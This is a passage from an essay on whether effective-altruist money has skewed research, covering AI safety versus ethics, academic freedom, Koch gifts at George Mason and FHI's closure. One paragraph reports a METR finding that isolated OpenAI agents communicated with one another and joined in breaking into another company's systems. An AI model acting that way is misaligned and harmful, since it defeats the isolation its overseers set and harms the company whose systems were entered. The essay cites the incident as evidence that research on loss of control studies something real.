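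Critics suspect that this growth has held back AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2026), call this the distraction argument, which holds that a focus on speculative catastrophes takes talent, funding and attention away from present harms. They used keywords and a language model to identify 6,442 papers on safety or ethics among 102,329 from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 2,874 were purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics and 609 about both. Ethics had slightly more, though two of the conferences specialise in it. The combined yearly total rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024.

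They also found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one camp. But they did not test the distraction argument, and a count of papers cannot show how many more would have been written if donors had chosen differently. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the themes of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. The two totals are close because of how the researchers collected the papers, so the totals do not indicate the sizes of the fields.

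Neither pair of researchers followed grants or careers, so their results don't show that AI ethics lost money or staff because of EA grants. Ahmed and her colleagues largely left AI ethics out of their study. Someone could test the claim by tracking researchers who moved between the fields, or by comparing what foundations gave to AI ethics before and after the longtermist money arrived.

### The reply from neglectedness

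Critics complain that donors steer scholars towards existential risk, and defenders have long replied that hardly anyone was working on it. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom compared the number of academic papers on various topics and found more about dung beetles than about human extinction. The comparison supports the argument that one more researcher can add the most in a neglected field, because the first people in a field can make the easy discoveries and those who come later have to work harder for less.

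Suppose that progress grows with the natural logarithm of the number of researchers, *N*. Then *k* more researchers add

ln((*N* + *k*) / *N*)

With logarithmic returns, five more people in a field of 10 add ln(15/10) = 0.405, about 81 times the ln(1005/1000) = 0.005 they would add in a field of 1,000. If the small field attracts money and grows to 500, another five people add only ln(505/500) = 0.010, about twice what they would add in the field of 1,000.

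AI safety has grown on roughly this scale. If we use papers as a proxy for researchers, five more at the three conferences in 2019 would have added ln(14/9) = 0.442. Five more in 2026 would add ln(1004/999) = 0.005, almost 90 times less. The neglectedness argument for funding AI safety was therefore much stronger in 2019 than it is now.

The formula does not measure importance. Five recruits to a ten-person field add 0.405 whatever the field studies, so a donor choosing between fields also has to judge how much each problem matters. In the example, the field of 10 is the better choice unless the larger field's problem is more than 81 times as important. Once the smaller field reaches 500 people, the larger one is the better choice if its problem is just over twice as important.

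The assumption that returns are logarithmic tends to overstate the value of extra work in small fields. Some fields are small because nobody knows how to make progress in them. In others, the first recruits achieve little because they have no colleagues or supervisors to learn from.

Ahmed says people in AI safety used to present it as the neglected subject while everyone else worked on ethics, but that the reverse is now true. 80,000 Hours replies that the AI industry is growing even faster than AI safety, in both money and staff. By the formula, though, how much an extra safety researcher adds depends on the size of the safety field, not the size of the industry. The industry's growth may well mean the problem is getting bigger or more urgent, but that is an argument from importance, and it needs evidence about the danger.

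Crary replies that longtermists have miscounted the people who work for the future. MacAskill presents longtermism as an extension of the ideals of movements such as those for civil rights and women's suffrage. Crary finds it preposterous for longtermists to take credit for concern about the future, since environmental and anti-racist campaigners have long fought for a livable one. If these campaigners count, a great many people work for the future, and a search for papers on human extinction misses nearly all of them. This is a good reply to the claim that philosophers were the first to care about the future. It is less effective against the narrower claim that few people in 2013 were studying how to control advanced AI, because those movements were not studying it either.

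In his *Review of The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew makes a point that is easier for effective altruists to accept. He says longtermists need a list of possible futures before they can weigh them by probability. The scenarios they discuss most come from prominent or loud people, or from science fiction. There is no reason to think these are an even sample of the possibilities, and nobody has a good account of what an even sample would be. People with similar outlooks tend to imagine similar things, so he suggests that liberation movements, artists and novelists could widen the list.

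A donor could unintentionally make this problem worse by funding only people who worry about the same few scenarios, because the others may then never enter the calculation. Pettigrew also notes that longtermists cannot reject revolution merely because it would probably fail, since they already recommend projects that only very slightly raise an extraordinarily small chance of a good future.

### Whether the worry about AI is justified

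In Delft, Crary also questioned whether AI companies are getting closer to AGI. She argued that language models would need agency to improve themselves and set off explosive technological growth, and that it was unclear why anyone should expect them to acquire it. By agency she means the ability to step back from an impulse to believe or do something and ask whether one should.

Language models already work as agents in the engineers' sense, in that they plan, use tools and carry out long tasks. techUK's *The release of the International AI Safety Report 2026* describes research groups whose AI agents review the literature, propose hypotheses, design experiments and analyse the data. An August 2026 investigation by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that OpenAI agents had communicated even though they were supposed to be isolated, and that many had joined in breaking into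 another company's systems.

Crary could reply that none of these agents stepped back and asked what it ought to do. That may be true, but a system can escape its developers' control without reflecting in her sense, and AI safety researchers study that loss of control. Her doubt is a reason to question some predictions about AGI, but not a good reason to think the research has no subject.

Incidents in which AI agents got out of control weaken the charge of distortion. If the test is whether a topic has grown faster than the arguments and evidence justify, these incidents justify some of the growth, even if donors caused all of it. A critic can still reply that the donors who began funding this work in 2015 had arguments but no such incidents, and so may have been partly lucky.

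None of this settles how to divide attention between AI safety and AI ethics. A break-in by AI agents is no evidence that biased hiring software or mistaken face recognition does less harm than people thought. How much each field should get depends on how bad the harms are, what another researcher would add, and whether people AI is harming now have a claim that cannot be outweighed by the number of people who might be harmed in the future. Crary and the longtermists disagree most about the last question. Some grants could serve both fields, though, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both are concerned with transparency, reproducibility and inadequate governance.

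## Donor intent and academic freedom

Even if EA money has changed what some scholars study, its defenders can say that nobody did anything wrong. Donors may choose what to support, and someone who pays for malaria research is not obliged to give the same amount to opera. Scholars may accept money to study questions they want to pursue. A philosopher who wants to work on human extinction and finds a donor to fund it has more freedom than before.

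Donor intent is a donor's purpose in making a gift, and the term also covers the claim that the recipient should keep to that purpose. Academic freedom is the freedom of scholars to choose questions and publish conclusions, and of universities to make academic decisions without outside control. Whether the two conflict depends on the terms of the gift.

### Four kinds of gift

A university can spend an unrestricted gift however it chooses. A gift restricted to a topic, such as pandemics, leaves scholars free to reach any conclusion. A gift tied to a conclusion pays only for work that supports the donor's view. Some gifts also give the donor a say in whom the university hires or what its scholars publish.

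The best-known standard is the 1940 statement of the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), which entitles teachers to full freedom in research and in publishing the results. A gift that requires a particular conclusion violates that freedom, and so does a donor's veto over publication. Giving a donor a say in hiring threatens the university's freedom, because the AAUP holds that appointments are mainly the faculty's responsibility. Funding research on a chosen topic is compatible with the statement as long as scholars can turn the money down and publish whatever they find. When the AAUP announced its *Recommended Principles to Guide Academy-Industry Relationships*, it said that the issues in industry-funded research also apply to government and nonprofit grants.

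When a gift pays for research, the Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT) also wants independent academic reviewers to award the grants and the university to explain how faculty can apply and what the selection criteria are (*Guiding Principles for University Collaborations*, 2012).

### Koch money at George Mason University

George Mason University in Virginia gave donors a formal role in hiring. Between 2003 and 2011 it accepted gifts for economics professorships, including several from the conservative Charles Koch Foundation. According to CBS News' *Documents show ties between Kochs and university*, a five-member committee chose the professors, and the donors named two of the five. If such a committee decides by majority vote, a candidate opposed by both of the donors' members needs all three other votes. The foundation could also name members of advisory boards, which could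 recommend firing a professor who failed to meet standards.

The university's president, Ángel Cabrera, had written in 2014 that academic freedom "is never for sale". In April 2018, the university released the documents, which a former student had spent years requesting. Cabrera then conceded in an email to the faculty, reproduced in Naked Capitalism's *Tyler Cowen, Koch Brothers Funding, Mercatus Center, George Mason University* (2018), that the agreements fell short of the independence he expected. But he said that all except the earliest left the final say on appointments to university procedures. The foundation's director of university relations, John Hardin, denied in *Statement from John Hardin Regarding the Recent Press Surrounding the Expired Grants* (2018) that donors had a say in hiring or firing. His denial is hard to reconcile with two seats on the selection committee, unless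 "a say" means the final say.

The foundation said its newer agreements had no such provisions. That March, George Mason University (2018) had announced $5 million from the foundation to hire three more economists. If that is right about the newer agreements, the foundation could enlarge a department it liked without having a seat on any committee.

No comparable hiring clause is publicly known in the EA grants to Oxford. Open Philanthropy's terms for GPI and FHI, the two Oxford institutes, affected how many people they hired and at what stage of their careers, but not which people. This is only moderate evidence that no such clause exists, because Open Philanthropy publishes descriptions of its grants, not the agreements.

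### What a donor can change

Chappell, who wrote the hostile review of the critics' book, has separately discussed how EA donors should fund philosophy. He doesn't address the critics there, and he warns that he is partly arguing for his own kind of work. He likes institutes for what he calls "mission alignment". Members of an ordinary department can work on whatever they like, but an institute can expect research relevant to its mission. Its fellowships also keep promising young philosophers in a profession with very few jobs.

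He is less sure about endowed chairs. A donor might pay for a chair in global priorities research, and the department might "capture" it by appointing whomever it would have hired anyway. The department could reply that academic freedom is meant to protect its right to choose its own colleagues. To prevent capture, a donor would have to define the chair's purpose narrowly or demand a role in the appointment, as the Koch foundation did, whereas funding a separate institute avoids that dispute.

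Donors can also fund individuals. The Forethought Foundation and Longview Philanthropy have paid for Chappell to teach less, which gave him time to write for a website about utilitarianism. These grants fit the defence well, since he was already doing this kind of work. They also involve selection, because the donors gave extra time to a philosopher whose views they liked. Chappell has asked readers to tell him if his work has influenced them, to improve his chances of future grants. This is a mild example of Crary's suspicion that recipients adapt to what funders want to see.

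Chappell, a philosopher who supports EA and has received funding from it, also thinks EA funders undervalue general ethical theory because they prefer applied topics such as AI safety and digital minds. He therefore shares some of the critics' worry about a narrow agenda.

In *Better Spent Elsewhere* (2024), the philosopher Jimmy Alfonso Licon argues that unrestricted gifts have the opposite problem. He doesn't mention EA's critics either. His example is the $75 million that the investor Bill Miller gave to the philosophy department at Johns Hopkins University in 2018, which Licon doesn't present as an EA gift. He predicts that Johns Hopkins will hire established philosophers from other universities, who will write much the same papers as before. Their old departments will hire replacements from elsewhere, and so on, until a few people who would otherwise have left academia get jobs. He expects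 that some of them will do poor work, and that others could have done more good as lawyers or medical researchers.

Licon cites a GiveWell estimate that saving a life costs $3,000 to $6,000, and says the gift could have saved about 2,500 people. At that cost, it could have saved between 12,500 and 25,000, which makes his comparison even less favorable to philosophy.

If Licon is right, the gifts that interfere least with scholars also do the least to change what they study. A donor who wants more work on a neglected question has to fund work on that question specifically. Defenders who say that EA grants added a great deal to a small field therefore cannot also say that the grants left the research agenda alone. They have to argue that the change was an improvement.

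### Criticism from inside the field

In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published "Democratising Risk", a paper criticising what they call the techno-utopian approach to existential risk. This approach combines longtermism, transhumanism and a form of utilitarianism that adds up everyone's wellbeing. Cremer and Kemp called for more variety in the field and more democratic decisions about risk.

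When Cremer (2021) announced *Democratising Risk* on the EA Forum, she said that some people, often senior scholars, had tried to stop its publication, largely because they feared offending funders. They had told Cremer and her co-author privately that criticising central figures in EA could lose people funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. "We don't know if these concerns are warranted," she wrote. Other effective altruists privately thanked the two for writing a paper that they themselves would not have dared to write.

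Several funders replied to her. MacAskill offered to help people find money for in-depth criticism of EA or longtermism. Another grantmaker said the paper would not be a "black mark" in any funding decision he made. A third commenter said whoever had warned the pair did not speak for Open Philanthropy, and the head of EA Funds said he was interested in funding critiques.

Some readers blamed the paper. One called it poorly argued and asked whether the threat to funding was real. Later, another pointed out that Émile Torres, by then a well-known opponent of longtermism, had worked on an early version, and suggested that this might explain the hostility. Cremer replied that the people who discouraged publication had not known about Torres's involvement, and that the paper had changed completely by then.

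Her account is good evidence that some senior scholars were afraid, but not that Open Philanthropy would have punished anyone. Even mistaken fear can silence people, and public promises can only partly remove it. Open Philanthropy has said that it turns down the vast majority of opportunities, for many reasons, and that most outsiders' guesses about why are wrong. A critic who is refused money may therefore never know whether the criticism affected the decision.

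Commenters under the post also argued about whether funders may favour people who agree with them. One thought it obvious that an animal rights funder could prefer applicants who care about animals. Another, Guy, worried that a funder might begin by requiring only that applicants take animals seriously, but end up rewarding those who favour welfare reforms if it keeps judging their work by its own impressions. In this way, a gift meant to support research on a topic can come to favour a particular conclusion, even if no agreement mentions one.

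In an interview with Jones and Klemperer (2022) in *Effective Altruism, Longtermism, and democracy*, Kemp made the stronger claim that MacAskill would not have had billionaires' backing if he had argued for moratoriums on some technologies and for shrinking the economy. But Tallinn's fund now seeks speed limits on AI, so at least one major donor is willing to fund restraint. Kemp was working at the Cambridge centre Tallinn co-founded when he gave the interview.

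GPI also employed a critic, the philosopher David Thorstad, as a research fellow. The notes to his podcast interview *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk* list three of his critical papers, including "Against the singularity hypothesis" and "High risk, low reward". The second argues that longtermists' pessimism about humanity's survival weakens their own case. If humanity had a 20% chance of dying out in every century, it would last only five centuries on average. Few of the trillions of future people would ever live, so surviving this century would be worth far less than longtermists suppose.

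Thorstad raised this serious objection while GPI was paying him, so EA money did not rule out dissent there. But he argued with probabilities and expected values, as longtermists do, so his case doesn't show that GPI would have hired a philosopher who agreed with Crary that such calculations are empty.

### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

Large grants did not protect the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) from decisions made by its own university, Oxford. In its closing statement, FHI said that Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had frozen its fundraising and hiring starting in 2020. The faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. The freeze may not have been complete, since Open Philanthropy lists a 2021 award to FHI.

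Most of the detail comes from FHI's side. Anders Sandberg, who wrote its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), warns that his history is not unbiased. In a statement that a commenter quotes in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, Oxford thanked the researchers but did not explain the decision.

The faculty could stop an institute from taking a donor's money and then close the institute, which is strong evidence that the faculty, not the donor, had the final authority. The faculty had less power over the wider research agenda. FHI says that AI companies, government agencies and other research centres now pursue topics that were once hard to establish in a single philosophy department.

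The closure also raises a question about the academic freedom of FHI's own researchers, because the faculty stopped them from raising money for research they wanted to do. Whether that was justified depends on the faculty's reasons. FHI had tried to shield its staff from "ordinary academic pressures", which may have helped them think boldly but may also have made them harder to supervise.

### The democratic objection

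Some critics would object to this arrangement even if every scholar felt free. In her 2023 article on longtermism, Crary argued that wealthy foundations decide what counts as good without really answering to the public. Their tax exemptions also reduce the money that voters can decide how to spend. A donor who sets up an institute for existential risk therefore sets a public priority, partly at public expense.

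The political philosopher Gwilym David Blunt objects to donors having such power, even if they use it well. In *Effective Altruism, Longtermism, and the Problem of Arbitrary Power*, he imagines a billionaire who offers you a better life if you become his slave, and promises to use his power only for your benefit. Blunt would refuse, because a right that depends on someone else's whim is only a privilege. He applies this argument to EA and large foundations in general, not to university research. A research fellow with a generous donor is much freer than a slave, but may also depend on the donor's continued goodwill.

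The political theorist Rob Reich shares the concern about tax-favoured wealth but thinks foundations can be useful to a democracy. Because they answer to neither voters nor customers, they can pay for long experiments that governments and companies would avoid. Research on dangers that may be decades away fits this description well. Reich is defending foundations in general, not replying to Crary or Blunt.

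The case for many independent funders answers Blunt more directly, because a scholar who can go elsewhere is not at one donor's mercy. Suppose each funder has an 80% chance of rejecting a critical project. With one funder, the project has a 20% chance of getting money. With five that decide independently, the chance that at least one accepts is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

If the other four copy the first, it stays at 20%. A commenter on Cremer's post argued that repeated rejection would be better evidence that someone's work was weak if there were more funders and they deferred to each other less.

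This answer works for universities as a whole, where scholars can also live on their salaries or apply for public grants. It is weaker in AI safety, where Coefficient Giving supplies most of the philanthropic money. New donors may reduce its share, but they will add less variety if they rely on the same advisers. Good Ventures once stopped funding a handful of areas that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and Open Philanthropy apologised to the affected grantees for surprising them. Even a cut of that size could do serious harm to people in a field with no other funder.

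Cremer wanted EA to break up its big funding bodies and give ordinary members some control over grants. According to a later verdict quoted in *How democratic is effective altruism really?*, she failed to persuade effective altruists to adopt any of her suggestions. Outside EA, *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?*, from the Georgetown Institute for the Study of Markets and Ethics, mentions "participatory funding", in which the people a foundation affects control it. This is difficult when most of those people have not been born. Some effective altruists also object that voters would avoid risky projects and overlook neglected causes. Democratic control would not necessarily make scholars freer either, since a public assembly can interfere with research as much as a donor can.

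### Crary's remedies

In her 2026 Delft talk, Crary proposed two ways to resist longtermism. The first is to support measures that keep private money from distorting public discourse, which for her means keeping it out of journalism, politics and education. The second is to protect universities, especially the humanities and social sciences, as places to study society with more than abstract and quantitative methods.

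She admits that the first would be difficult while wealth is so unequal, and she does not say what would replace the lost funds. Her complaint about tax exemptions suggests taxing large fortunes and letting public research councils spend the revenue. But she says that austerity policies hit the humanities and social sciences hardest. Without private money, these subjects would depend more on the governments that have been cutting their budgets. A full ban would also end gifts from donors like Miller, who paid for philosophy without asking for longtermism.

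Narrower rules would address part of her concern. Universities could publish their gift agreements, keep donors off selection committees and have independent reviewers award the grants. Such rules would have prevented the arrangements at George Mason. They would do less about which topics get studied, because a donor could still fund an institute on one topic and leave other topics without money.

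Her second remedy is more promising because it doesn't require anyone to give up a grant. Chappell values fellowships because good young philosophers struggle to find permanent jobs. If universities created more of those jobs, more philosophers could turn down a donor's topic.
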